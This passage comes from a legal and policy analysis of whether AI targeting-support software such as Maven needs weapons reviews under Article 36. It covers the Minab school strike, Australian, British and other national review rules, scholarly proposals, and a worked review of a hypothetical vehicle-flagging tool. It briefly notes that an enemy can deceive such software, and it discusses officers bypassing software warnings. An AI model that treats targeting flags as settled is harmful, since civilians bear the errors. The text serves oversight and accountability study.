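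The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a claim by CNN's sources that the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed the warnings for "expediency".

Bloomberg's account, which gives AI the largest role, reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) summarizes the same investigation, in which officials listed overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts as causes. Erfan's headline is too strong, since AI was only one of the four causes they listed. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, believes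 that a person made the final decision.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, since all of them are compatible with a person having approved an outdated record. The Los Angeles Times and CNN disagree on whether the planners had a warning, but both could be right if the platform showed a general alert about old data while the note about this site was in another system. The main dispute is whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only displayed one that the Defense Intelligence Agency had listed years before. If Maven proposed it, the software turned an old error into a new recommendation, but if Maven only displayed it, the same mistake could have happened with a paper list.

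Congress has not settled the matter. On September 16, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. They were apparently speaking at the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission, a body of the House, listed witnesses from universities, research institutes and human rights groups, but nobody speaking for the Pentagon or Palantir. The panel could therefore explain the danger of hasty approval, but not what happened on the day.

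Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS that Congress lacked the detail to know whether a person always approves strikes, and that he was "not looking for detail like that" (*House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*). In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn were still drafting questions for legislators to ask the department (*Questions for Congress*, 2026).

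### What the existing checks could have caught

The Tomahawk would pass a weapons review, and nothing suggests that it malfunctioned at Minab. The error was in the choice of target, so the checks on data, software and individual strikes matter more than the weapons review.

Testing is the most direct check on the software. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 show that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. The models have probably improved since. A commander could use figures like these to restrict the image recognition to clear days, but the figures do not include a false alarm rate. They also have no bearing on Minab, where a model that correctly recognized every building would still have shown a building inside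 an old military compound, unless someone had asked it to look for signs of a school.

Recognition tests also don't measure civilian harm. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigor, but its evidence is mostly about speed. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm rose during Maven's early use in Somalia, with no sign that the AI reduced it. This does not prove that the software caused the rise, but a program that began in 2017 should have better evidence by now on how Maven affects civilian harm.

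Acquisition rules govern what the Pentagon buys and who answers for the program. As a program of record, Maven should get formal training, maintenance and testing, which Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer now at Georgetown University, says the services had put off. In the defense act for fiscal year 2026, Congress also required a standard way of assessing the AI models the department uses, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Such an assessment could find that a model invents facts or misreads images, but it would not normally cover the Defense Intelligence Agency's target records, which contained the bad information in the Minab case.

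Legal advice is the stage of review closest to the strike. Directive 2311.01 requires commanders to have qualified legal advisers, who can ask what a building is, who is inside it and whether the expected harm is excessive. At ten minutes a target, reviewing a thousand targets would occupy 21 lawyers for an eight-hour shift, which is feasible for a force of that size. But lawyers work from the target file, so if it wrongly identifies a building as a naval facility, even careful advice will rest on that error.

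A reviewer of Maven could have helped most by requiring an analyst to compare each target with recent imagery before anyone could send it forward. If CNN's sources are right, the platform had only a warning, which officers in a hurry could click past. The American weapons rules do not clearly require anyone to review Maven, so they do not require anyone to impose such a block. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Software is well suited to spotting a new wall in a series of photographs, so this is a sensible use of it, provided that officers have to act on its alerts.

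### The Pentagon and Palantir on responsibility

The Pentagon told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has likewise said that AI processes data and humans make the final decision on targets.

Palantir in effect also leaves targeting to the customer. When DefenseScoop asked about Maven, a spokesperson said the company was proud to support the armed forces and referred questions on "Maven or any other military programs" to the Pentagon, which declined to comment, citing operational security. Palantir's position fits the law of war, which binds commanders whatever advice they receive. It also suits a vendor that wants to dispute causation in a lawsuit.

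It does not answer every question about the product. Palantir sells Maven as a service, so its work continues after delivery. Its engineers connect the data sources, and the design of the screen affects whether a user notices that a record is ten years old. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has produced image-recognition models for Maven, and Anthropic supplied the language model, so a family from Minab would have to show whose part failed.

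On the present evidence, the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated record suggests that the government is responsible. If Maven warned its users, that would help Palantir. The strongest basis for a claim against Palantir is Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the site, because a vendor could reasonably have foreseen that some stored records would be out of date. To test that claim, a court would need the record of what the screen showed before the strike.

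## What reviews cover in Australia, Britain and other treaty states

Article 36 binds Australia and Britain but lets each party organize its own reviews. A program like Lavender or the example tool is therefore reviewed only if national rules lead someone to submit it and the reviewers classify it as a means or method of warfare.

### Australia

Military legal officers conduct Australia's reviews, following an internal guide that the Australian Defence Force revised in 2024. Colonel Damian Copeland, then the force's director of operations and international law, described the new version in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024). The first part defines terms and assigns responsibilities. The second sets out the traditional analysis. Reviewers decide whether the item is a weapon, means or method, check whether a specific ban applies, and then apply the general bans on unnecessary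 suffering and indiscriminate effects. National policy may add further limits. According to Buchan, reviewers can also find an item "generally lawful" and attach conditions to its use.

Copeland notes that the traditional analysis does not normally cover distinction, proportionality and precautions, because those rules concern particular attacks. This is a serious gap for software that recommends targets, because its main danger is leading people to attack the wrong one. The guide's third part adds an analysis of whether software can perform its targeting functions lawfully. This part covers new and emerging technology, including autonomous weapons, so reviewers could also apply it to decision support.

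An internal Australian Department of Defence rule, released under freedom of information, sets the timing of reviews. Staff must involve the department's lawyers at every formal decision point in the study, development, adoption or acquisition of a new or "materially modified" weapon, means or method. The lawyers must review it before it enters service. The rule also binds contractors if their contracts include it.

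Australia accepts that software alone can need a review. Its position on cyber operations, reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal, is that a cyber capability can in certain circumstances be a weapon, means or method. The Australian Government's *Australia's Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report* (2025), which deals with military AI other than autonomous weapons, states that Australia reviews new means and methods that use AI. Buchan argues that Lavender is a means of warfare and cites in support a 2023 article that Copeland co-wrote. The article is not government policy, but an Australian reviewer would probably reach the same conclusion about the example tool.

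Decision-support tools may not reach a legal reviewer. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) apply to all AI in the armed forces, including software that analyzes data for commanders. All of it must be lawful, and a named official must be accountable for each system. But the instruction to seek advice about an Article 36 review appears under the heading "AI in weapon systems" and concerns AI "in a weapon system". An officer buying a stand-alone program to flag vehicles could reasonably conclude that the instruction does not apply. The older internal rule is broader but somewhat circular, because staff must consult lawyers about a new means of warfare but have to recognize it as one first.

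Australia has gone further for autonomous weapons, which it plans to review throughout their life. Copeland divides the review into three stages. Lawyers first tell the designers which rules the weapon must meet, then decide before its use in war whether it is lawful, and finally monitor whether it stays lawful in service. He wrote in March 2024 that the Australian Defence Force would test the new analysis of targeting functions for 12 to 24 months, so the trial should have ended by March 2026. The policy published in March 2026 contains no results from it.

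### Britain

British rules are much clearer about software. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews*, a short 2016 account, lists equipment that needs a legal review although it does no damage itself. The list includes sights, laser designators, data links and "software used for processing target data". That phrase covers the example tool and would cover Lavender and Maven, whether or not they are connected to a weapon. It could also cover a spreadsheet of target coordinates.

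Lawyers from the Navy, Army and Air Force carry out the reviews at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, a ministry think tank outside the three services' chains of command. One lawyer follows each project and drafts the advice. The procurement team checks that the draft describes the technology correctly, and a second lawyer also has to sign it. Its footnotes list the tests, trials and computer models that support the conclusions.

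Lawyers conduct reviews when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to buying a particular product, and when the product enters service. In an emergency they can give their advice orally and write it up afterwards. They conduct their own review even if another country already uses the same equipment, because states have different legal obligations and interpret them differently.

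When the lawyers decide that an item such as a new tactical radio needs no review, they record the decision in a "non-review", so a file exists even for software that they do not count as a means of warfare.

Since November 2024, Britain has also had general rules on military AI, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2024). They cover image recognition for surveillance, decision-support tools that propose courses of action, and much administrative software, but exclude public search engines and low-risk office tools. The rules use "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones.

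The compulsory legal step is to seek "appropriate legal advice" at the start of an AI project and at any relevant later stage, so that the team identifies and obeys all applicable national and international law. Depending on the project, that may include data protection law or the law of armed conflict.

This advice is not an Article 36 review. The rules on AI set no form for it and do not require a second lawyer's signature, and the adviser does not have to determine whether using the system would break international law in some or all circumstances. However, teams seek the advice "through existing channels", which should lead to the weapons reviewers when the software processes target data. The rules also require an analysis of how people and AI divide the work, partly to supply evidence for legal reviews, so they treat those reviews as a separate process.

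The ethical risk assessment in the same rules is a matter of policy, not law. Each team rates the likelihood and impact of ethical harm, and the rating determines who must approve the project, from managers within a service up to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, a minister. The rating reflects the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended, so a team assessing the example tool might count the analyst's check as a working safeguard and rate the risk as moderate, although the analyst has about thirty seconds for each flag.

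On paper, Britain would give the example tool legal advice, an ethical risk assessment and an Article 36 review. A program that plans fuel deliveries would get the first two and perhaps a non-review. Planning software that compares possible attacks without nominating targets is a harder case, because the AI rules clearly cover it but the 2016 list covers it only if it processes target data. The ministry says its lawyers advise on doubtful cases.

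Practice may be less complete. The ministry described the AI rules as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. For AI already in use, it only recommends compliance as far as possible. Companies must get their own legal advice on how they develop their products, so they can't treat the ministry's review as legal advice to them.

### Seven other national definitions

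Other European parties define the subject of a review quite differently. The *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) summarizes national authorities' answers to a questionnaire. It does not include Denmark, whose definition below comes from its 2016 military manual, as quoted by Buchan. The last column applies each definition to the example tool.

| State | What must be reviewed | Does this cover the example tool? |
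|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Weapons and weapon systems designed to put people or equipment out of action; "means" has the same definition; methods are tactics and techniques | Probably not, though the way an army uses it may be a method |
| Denmark | All weapons, weapon systems and delivery systems | Probably not, unless it is part of a weapon system |
| Germany | Weapons; other objects that directly influence offensive or defensive capabilities; plans, concepts and doctrines for operations | Probably |
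| Netherlands | Any instrument intended to cause harm or damage; methods only rarely | Probably not |
| Norway | Means, weapon systems and substances particularly suited for combat; systems that support operational planning | Yes, at least as a planning system |
| Sweden | All types of weapons, and new military means and methods, without a fuller definition | Unclear |
| Switzerland | All new weapons, and methods, without a formal definition | Unclear |

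Germany's definition of "means" is close to McClelland's but adds defensive capabilities, so it would cover a program that detects incoming attacks as well as one that finds targets. Norway is the only one of the seven whose definition mentions planning systems. Norway requires these systems to be assessed under international law, though not necessarily by the committee that advises on weapons.

A narrow national definition does not reduce a party's duty under the treaty. If the example tool is a means of warfare within Article 36, the Netherlands must review it even if its own definition leaves the tool out. In practice, though, the national wording affects which items officials submit for review. Dutch reviews begin when one of the armed services asks for one. In Belgium, the person in charge of a project must notify the ministry's legal director, who can end the process by deciding that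 the item is not a weapon, means or method. An officer who thinks reviews cover only instruments that cause harm is unlikely to submit a database.

The Netherlands told Boulanin and Verbruggen that its reviews do not usually cover reliability, since the procurement process already examines it. That makes sense for a rifle, which might jam and endanger the soldier carrying it. But unreliable targeting software endangers the civilians it flags, so a reviewer who left its error rate to the procurement staff would miss the main legal question. Dutch reviewers do consider problems with a weapon's targeting and can take reliability data into account if someone supplies them, so they can ask for the false alarm rate.

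Review bodies are also used to imposing limits. By 2017 the Dutch commission had approved very few weapons without conditions. The Dutch minister's final decision binds all the armed forces, whereas the Belgian, Norwegian and Swedish bodies only give advice.

### How many states hold reviews, and who can check

Buchan compares fewer than twenty reviewing countries with more than 170 treaty parties. The first figure comes from a July 2019 article by Patrick Griffiths in *The Strategist*, an Australian commentary site. It covers countries worldwide, so it may include the United States and Israel, which are not parties. If it does, at most 17 parties were known to hold reviews, or about one in ten.

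The figure is old, and it is a minimum because it counts only states known to conduct reviews. A state may have a single official review a purchase and never announce it. But the other evidence suggests that the true number is low. Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote that only a "very limited number" of states were known to have a formal procedure, and described nine, including the United States. Fourteen states attended a forum on reviews that Britain held in 2015. Experts from eight states attended a meeting in Sydney in April 2024, according to the extract from its report in barnoldlaw's *Weapons* (2024). States that conduct reviews are the most likely to attend such meetings, though attendance does not prove that a state conducts them.

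A state with a review procedure may still review few weapons. Sweden has had a procedure since 1974, and in 2017 its reviewers were examining only two or three weapons a year. The number of states that have reviewed decision-support software is unknown and probably much smaller than twenty. Copeland found limited evidence of how states review even ordinary weapons, and less for autonomous ones.

States differ in how secret they keep their reviews. Britain stresses that its reviews deal with classified information about how weapons perform. Belgium does not classify its reviews, but only officials who need them can read them. The Netherlands has a similar rule, partly to protect manufacturers' proprietary information, so the secrecy also protects the company that a claimant might want to sue. Germany decides on access case by case. Sweden and New Zealand are more open because the public can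 request records under their freedom of information laws. A claimant would have the best chance of seeing a review there, although neither country has to release classified details.

States can disclose their review procedures more easily than the results. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja argue in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025) that being open about how a state reviews AI builds confidence even if the findings stay secret. Australia has hosted three expert workshops since 2023 and contributed to a UN online portal where states can share their procedures. This could encourage more states to start, but it will not show whether a particular program passed, or with what error rate.

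### When an update makes software "new"

Article 36 covers "new" weapons, means and methods, but software can change every week. A reviewer of a rifle knows that soldiers will carry the weapon he examined. AI removes that "natural finish line", according to Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it*. Reviews usually follow the fixed stages of a purchase, but Goussac and Liivoja compare buying some military AI to buying a service, since the supplier keeps changing the product.

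Buchan would require a new review of a modified weapon only if the change is material, which he judges case by case. A program that defends an army's own networks needs a new review if the army modifies it to pursue attackers into theirs, but a drone that engineers make lighter to save fuel does not. He would also require a new review when a state's legal obligations change, even if the weapon stays the same.

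Some states use a lower threshold for repeating a legal review. Britain reviews a system again after "any change" in its use or capability. Switzerland does so when a modification alters a weapon's performance or intended use. Australia's plan for autonomous weapons goes furthest, because legal supervision would continue throughout their service.

The choice matters if an officer moves the example tool, with its software unchanged, from the road near the front, where about 9% of its flags are wrong, to the quieter road, where 52% are. Britain would require a new review because the use has changed. Buchan's test can be argued either way because it refers to a material change to the means itself, though the increase in the proportion of wrong flags looks material. A condition limiting the tool to roads near the front would avoid the question.

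Small updates raise a different problem, because changes that each seem too minor to matter can add up. If the vendor releases ten updates that each raise the false alarm rate by a tenth of a percentage point, each adds about 50 false flags a day. After the tenth, the rate has doubled to 2%, and the tool wrongly flags 990 civilian vehicles a day, 69% of all its flags. Buchan's test works only if reviewers compare each version with the one they approved, not with the one before it.

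Reviewing every update would catch this, but a tool updated weekly would need 52 reviews a year, while Sweden's whole system was handling two or three. Lawyers with that workload would probably approve updates as quickly as the analyst approves flags. Continuous monitoring is more realistic if engineers do the measuring and call the lawyers when a result crosses a fixed limit.

A material-change test can work if the first review sets a maximum false alarm rate and requires a new review if the system exceeds it. Dutch practice already allows an approval to include a date for another review. Britain's AI rules require teams to repeat the ethical risk assessment when "material changes to scope or outputs" alter the risk. A trigger based on outputs suits machine learning better than one based on functions, since a retrained program may do the same job much worse. But the British trigger applies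 to the policy assessment, not to the Article 36 review.

Each of these tests requires someone to tell the reviewers about the change, and the vendor will often know first. Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and proprietary claims can keep companies from sharing information with states. The purchase contract should therefore require the vendor to report each update, with new error rates measured on the same test data. If the vendor then failed to report a worse version, the army could show that it had approved a different product.

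## Proposals to read Article 36 more widely

National definitions differ so much that Norway would review the example tool and the Netherlands probably would not. Several scholars argue that states can resolve these differences without a new treaty. Some propose a test for which programs Article 36 covers, and others describe how to examine software once a state has decided to review it.

### Klonowska's four criteria

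Klonowska objects to the common name "weapons review" because Article 36 also covers means and methods of warfare. She says the drafters deliberately left these terms undefined so that no state could escape the duty by building a tool outside a fixed definition. The Netherlands and Switzerland conceded in 2017 that what counts as a means, apart from weapons, is "up for debate". Klonowska proposes that states review "technologies of warfare", which they would identify using four criteria.

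A reviewer would first consider whether the item or its expected use might break international law. The item must also be integral to military decisions, especially targeting decisions. It must supply actionable information, meaning that it interprets or filters data before a person sees them, as target-recognition software does but a plain video feed does not. Finally, the army must intend to use it in the conduct of hostilities to support critical decisions.

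The Asser Institute's *New publication on Article 36 and AI Decision-Support Systems* (2021) summarizes the journal article in which she first proposed the test. It says that no state should deploy an item that meets all four criteria without carefully examining its legality. The original test required that an item contribute to offensive capability. The later wording requires only use in hostilities, so it also covers defensive tools such as missile-warning software.

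The table applies the later version to the example tool, to a program that displays maps, and to one that plans fuel deliveries.

| Criterion | Example tool | Mapping program | Fuel planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Might its use break the law? | Yes, with 495 wrong flags a day | Possibly, if the map is out of date | Rarely |
| Is it integral to targeting decisions? | Yes | Often | No |
| Does it supply actionable information? | Yes, it reduces 50,000 vehicles to 945 | No, it displays | Yes, it recommends routes |
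| Is it for use in hostilities, to support critical decisions? | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Review needed? | Yes | No | No |

The mapping program is exempt from review because it only displays information, and the fuel planner is exempt because it has no part in choosing targets. Either could lose its exemption if a feature is added. For example, if the map's vendor adds a layer that colors buildings by their probable military use, the program would interpret data for targeting and meet all four criteria.

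The criteria also cover an Israeli program that McClelland's definition of "means" might not. The program turned phone signals into population estimates for each block of Gaza, and officers reportedly used those estimates in planning attacks, so it meets all four criteria.

They work less well for the strike on the school in Minab. If Maven merely displayed the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated record, the display supplied no actionable information in Klonowska's sense, even though the error in the record was fatal. Her later doctoral thesis, *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (Klonowska 2026), also weakens the distinction between displaying and processing. It draws on interviews with American and Dutch military practitioners and concludes that AI dashboards influence what their users notice and act on. A map that omits the age of its records influences them too. A reviewer could fix the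 criterion by checking what a display leaves out as well as what it adds.

### Reviewing functions instead of labels

Copeland's functional review, which he describes in the Lieber Institute's series, avoids much of the argument over labels. The reviewer divides a system into its functions and examines those that the targeting rules govern. For each one, they identify the rule, the standard of compliance and the setting where the army will use the system, then obtain performance data and analyze the legal risk. They also decide how much human control the function needs and who is responsible for it. Testers then try the system in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactics, because it may perform a function lawfully in one scenario but not in another.

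Copeland designed this as an extra step in reviewing autonomous weapons, so he could assume that the system needed a review. Goussac and Liivoja, also writing for the Lieber Institute, extend it to any military AI. They warn that an overly "legalistic" approach to deciding whether a review is due can make reviews less useful. They would first identify which of the system's functions international law regulates in any way.

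This changes which functions need review. The example tool still needs a review because it separates military from civilian vehicles, but most of the fuel planner does not. If the planner also proposes sites for fuel depots, however, that function falls under the Protocol's rule that parties must, where feasible, avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. A reviewer would then examine the choice of sites but not the delivery schedule, whereas Klonowska's criteria would exclude the whole program from review.

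The functional approach has a weaker legal basis, however. A treaty party that fails to review a means of warfare breaches Article 36, but one that skips a functional review of a program that is not a means of warfare may breach only its own policy. Goussac and Liivoja accept that a state might conduct a review because of its general duty to implement the law of armed conflict, or because national policy requires it. Their approach therefore suits a state that wants to review its software, but gives critics little legal basis to challenge one that does not. Klonowska's reading would bind every party if states accepted it.

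In *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, Vestner and Rossi of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy reach a similar conclusion by looking at what the reviewer has to do. They hold that a review of any AI system used in relation to targeting must test it against targeting law, which traditional reviews leave to commanders. Engineers normally check that a system meets its specifications and suits its purpose before lawyers review it. Vestner and Rossi argue that with AI the legal and technical assessments merge, because someone has to turn the law into technical specifications before the engineers can do their checks.

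The example tool turns the legal rule about doubt into a score threshold above which it flags a vehicle. An engineer who sets the threshold without a lawyer in effect decides how much doubt is acceptable.

In *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano look to cyber operations for practical models. Armies often tailor a hacking tool to one target and change it repeatedly, so legal reviewers of these tools faced the problem of constant modification early. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, calls for a new review after significant changes but not after minor ones that leave the operational effects the same. Germany reviews cyber tools while planning the operation, together with the precautions that the law requires before an attack. Vestner and Borgesano also suggest AI laboratories modeled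 on cyber ranges, the closed networks on which armies practice, though they concede that realistic simulation is hard.

Vestner and Borgesano would include targeting rules in the review only when a system makes targeting-law assessments autonomously. This is narrower than Vestner and Rossi's proposal and might exclude the example tool, which sends its flags to an analyst. The wider proposal is better because an analyst with thirty seconds for each flag may add little to the software's assessment.

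### A review of the example tool

In *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sanders and Copeland set out six questions for reviewers of autonomous weapons. Both were legal officers in the Australian Army. Their method also works for software that only advises, if the reviewer treats the analyst as part of the system.

The reviewer begins with the tool's functions, which are to collect images of vehicles, compare them with examples and flag the ones that look military. Comparing and flagging engage targeting law, chiefly distinction and the duty to do what is feasible to verify a target. Collecting the images engages the right to privacy, since cameras that monitor 50,000 vehicles a day also record where civilians go. The tool has no information about passengers or bystanders, so the reviewer should record that a flag does not help assess proportionality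 and that the commander needs another source of information for that assessment.

Sanders and Copeland take the reviewer's standard from the case of Stanislav Galić, in which the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required a "reasonable belief" that a person or object is a lawful target. On the quiet road, where 1% of vehicles are military, a flagged vehicle is more likely to be civilian, so a flag alone cannot support that belief. Near the front, about 91% of flags are right, but the law sets no percentage at which a belief becomes reasonable. Klonowska cautions that the confidence scores AI systems attach to their results do not translate directly into the legal concept of doubt. In both places, it is safer to treat a flag as a reason to look at a vehicle and never as sufficient grounds for attacking it.

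How accurate the analysts must be depends on the road. Suppose the army allows at most 1% of approved targets to be civilian, and suppose the analysts approve every real military vehicle. They must then reject more than 99% of the wrong flags on the quiet road, but only about 90% near the front. Analysts who approve 8% of wrong flags, roughly the adjusted rate for the West Point cadets, would meet the standard near the front but fall far short of it on the quiet road.

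Those analysts would still wrongly approve about 36 civilian vehicles a day near the front, compared with about 40 on the quiet road, because civilian traffic is nearly as heavy there. Restricting the tool to the front therefore greatly improves the ratio of right to wrong targets but barely reduces the number of civilians in danger. A reviewer who looked only at the ratio would miss this, so the review also needs a condition that reduces the number of wrong approvals.

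The false alarm rate has to come from a test, and a small test measures it only roughly. If the army tests the tool on 1,000 civilian vehicles and it wrongly flags ten, the measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8% (the 95% confidence interval). On the quiet road, between 35% and 66% of flags would then be wrong. To measure the rate to within 0.2 percentage points, the army needs about 9,500 civilian vehicles, none of them from the vendor's training data.

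An average can also hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose one civilian vehicle in ten is a farm truck, and the tool wrongly flags 5.5% of farm trucks but only 0.5% of other civilian vehicles. The overall rate is still 1%, yet farm trucks account for 272 of the 495 wrong flags. Sanders and Copeland recommend a matrix that records performance on each legal rule under each set of conditions, such as light, terrain, distance and obstruction. For this tool, the matrix should also include vehicle type.

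A review can find an item unlawful, lawful, or lawful with restrictions. Sanders and Copeland imagine a drone that identifies military objects to the required standard from 300 metres, but only from 30 metres in smoke or cloud, and they would restrict its use accordingly. A lawyer reviewing the example tool could also approve it with restrictions.

| Condition | Reason | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
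| Use only where at least one vehicle in ten is military | About 9% of flags are wrong there, against 52% on the quiet road | Share of traffic flagged each day |
| An analyst confirms each target from a source other than the tool's image | A flag alone does not support a reasonable belief | Sources the analyst opened |
| No analyst handles more than 240 flags in a shift | This allows two minutes for each | Flags per analyst |
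| Nobody changes the threshold without a new review | Loosening it raises false flags from 99 to 495 a day on the quiet road | Log of settings |
| No use at night or in dust until testers have covered those conditions | The error rate there is unknown | Time and weather for each flag |

Limiting flags means missing more military vehicles. Near the front the tool flags 4,950 vehicles a day, which would take 21 analysts. At the strict setting it would flag 3,590, enough for 15 analysts, and only about 2.5% of the flags would be wrong, but it would miss 1,500 military vehicles a day instead of 500. A lawyer can insist that someone choose the setting openly and record the reasons, but the commander has to judge how much the missed vehicles matter.

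The army can monitor the first condition with the tool's own output. If *f* is the share of all traffic that the tool flags, then the proportion of military vehicles on the road is

*π* = (*f* − *q*) / (*s* − *q*),

where *s* is again the detection rate and *q* the false alarm rate. At one military vehicle in ten, the tool flags 9.9% of traffic. If it flags only 5%, about 4.5% of the vehicles are military and 19% of the flags are wrong, so the army should stop using the tool there. The formula fails if the software gets worse, because extra false flags make the road look more military than it is. A second team therefore has to investigate a random sample of flags, including ones the analysts approved.

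Those checks provide triggers for a new review. The reviewer could require one if the measured false alarm rate passes 1.5%, if the vendor retrains the model, or if the army wants to use the tool on another kind of road. A strike on a civilian vehicle that the tool had flagged should also trigger a review. Article 36 (2016), a British campaign group named after the rule, lists automatic re-review on new evidence of harm among the lessons drawn from other fields of regulation in its work with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. Without that trigger, an army could investigate the strike and discipline the analyst but not review the software.

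### Why the data are hard to get

The worked review is simpler than a real one because it starts from known error rates. Goussac and Liivoja name several features of military AI that make these rates hard to obtain or keep current. One is reliability, since testers cannot easily predict how a model will behave in untested conditions when nobody can explain how it gets from an image to a flag. Buchan adds that a system may pass every test through "more luck than judgement". An enemy can also deceive the software, for instance by altering a school bus so that it is mistaken for a military transport. A false alarm rate measured on ordinary traffic does not account for such deception.

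Another difficulty is that AI systems are constantly updated. Klonowska uses "tinkering" to describe how engineers retrain and adjust AI systems at the front, alongside the commanders who use them. In the University of Amsterdam's *AI's mistakes in warfare* (2026), she said that armies usually cannot test updated systems adequately, and that small changes to the code can have big consequences. She also reports in her thesis that confidence scores often frustrate users, and that militaries have experimented with preset thresholds so that users reject the system less often. Militaries therefore have practical reasons to change the threshold that Vestner and Rossi would have lawyers help set, and a unit used to such changes may resent a locked threshold.

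The war in Ukraine has made the problem urgent. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* warns that the pace of innovation at the Ukrainian front generally strains American policy on weapons reviews. According to *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026), a notice from Harvard Law School's Program on International Law and Armed Conflict, the ICRC brought legal advisers, soldiers and engineers together in Kyiv in April 2026 to discuss reviews where many small developers supply the army and systems change continuously.

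Testing can remain practical despite updates for a tool as simple as the example. Checking 9,500 civilian vehicles at a minute each takes about 20 eight-hour shifts, but the army can reuse the set to test every later version. It must keep the set secret, because a vendor that had it could tune the software to pass. Traffic also changes, so someone has to replace part of the set from time to time.

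The developer often has better data than the army. Goussac and Liivoja note that a developer may hold extensive performance records that a reviewer could use, and that states have to plan how to obtain them. For the example tool, a reviewer would want the results for each vehicle type, not just the average in the vendor's brochure. The state must still make its own assessment, so those results would only be a starting point.

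Goussac and Liivoja wrote in 2025 that a guide to such problems, *Good Practices in the Legal Review of Weapons*, which they prepared with four colleagues, including Copeland, was forthcoming. In their preview, they write that advice that a system's normal use would be unlawful should override any advice in favor of buying it, but that officials may still reject a system for technical, ethical or other reasons if they are advised that its use is lawful. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarizes a meeting in Geneva in March 2025 at which government officials presented their national practices, including some for AI in general.

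### Whether wider reviews would be worth the cost

Few states review even their weapons, and those that do have small staffs. If every program with some influence on targeting needed a full review, lawyers would either fall far behind or start signing forms unread. This is a reason to sort programs quickly, but it is a weak argument for excluding software altogether. Klonowska's criteria screen out most office and supply programs, and a short note can record why. Buchan allows a lighter review while a state is only studying a system, and a more streamlined one at adoption if an earlier review found the system lawful. Training can add reviewers over time, and the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo, Italy, already covers AI-enabled decision-support tools in its course *Legal Review of New Tech Weapons*. Engineers who can run the tests may be harder to find than lawyers.

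A wider reading also blurs the limits of the duty. Officials could disagree in good faith about whether a map is "integral" to a decision or whether a filter alters information "significantly". But the present terms are no clearer, as the argument over Lavender showed. Officials can at least answer functional questions, such as whether a product ranks vehicles or only shows them, by looking at the product. Some doubtful cases will remain, but reviewing a harmless map is a much smaller mistake than failing to review a program that misidentifies people.

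When an army builds a tool for a single operation, a review of the software may repeat work that legal advisers already do before a strike. Most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* thought that advice from a legal adviser at the right level of command could replace a formal review of a cyber tool. But the army uses the example tool every day on thousands of vehicles, and an adviser who sees one flagged truck cannot know the error rate unless a reviewer has put it in the file. Klonowska argues that commanders must judge whether relying on an AI system is reasonable in the particular situation. To do that, they need the tests and conditions that a review produces.

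The hardest objection to answer is that approval may make people less careful. The West Point cadets deferred more to an adviser that the researchers described as extensively tested, and the words "legally reviewed" could easily have the same effect on a hurried analyst. Klonowska sees a related danger in tinkering, where the promise of steady improvement hides a system's flaws and makes its risks seem normal. A conditional approval could likewise lead people to stop questioning a 9% error rate.

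The campaign group Article 36 went further in 2016, arguing that national reviews could not deal adequately with autonomous weapons and that states needed to agree on common limits, though it still welcomed better reviews. Its work with the Harvard clinic also points to independent bodies that enforce compliance, publication of some results, and clear political responsibility for the outcome. Those measures would make a careless approval easier to expose, but would not by themselves make an analyst examine a flag more carefully.

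The approval could also be a notice on the analyst's screen instead of a certificate. It could show that about one flag in eleven is wrong on this road in daylight, and give the date of the last test. An army could test whether the notice works by mixing vehicles of known identity into the analysts' queue and counting how many wrong flags they approve with and without it.

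## Proposals for new rules in Congress and at the United Nations

A wider reading of Article 36 would have little effect on American software, because the United States is not a party to the Protocol. Congress can create its own review duty, and several senators proposed one in 2026, after the war with Iran and a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes a sworn court filing from that June by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The officer said that a government version of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had contributed to Maven workflows that helped deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

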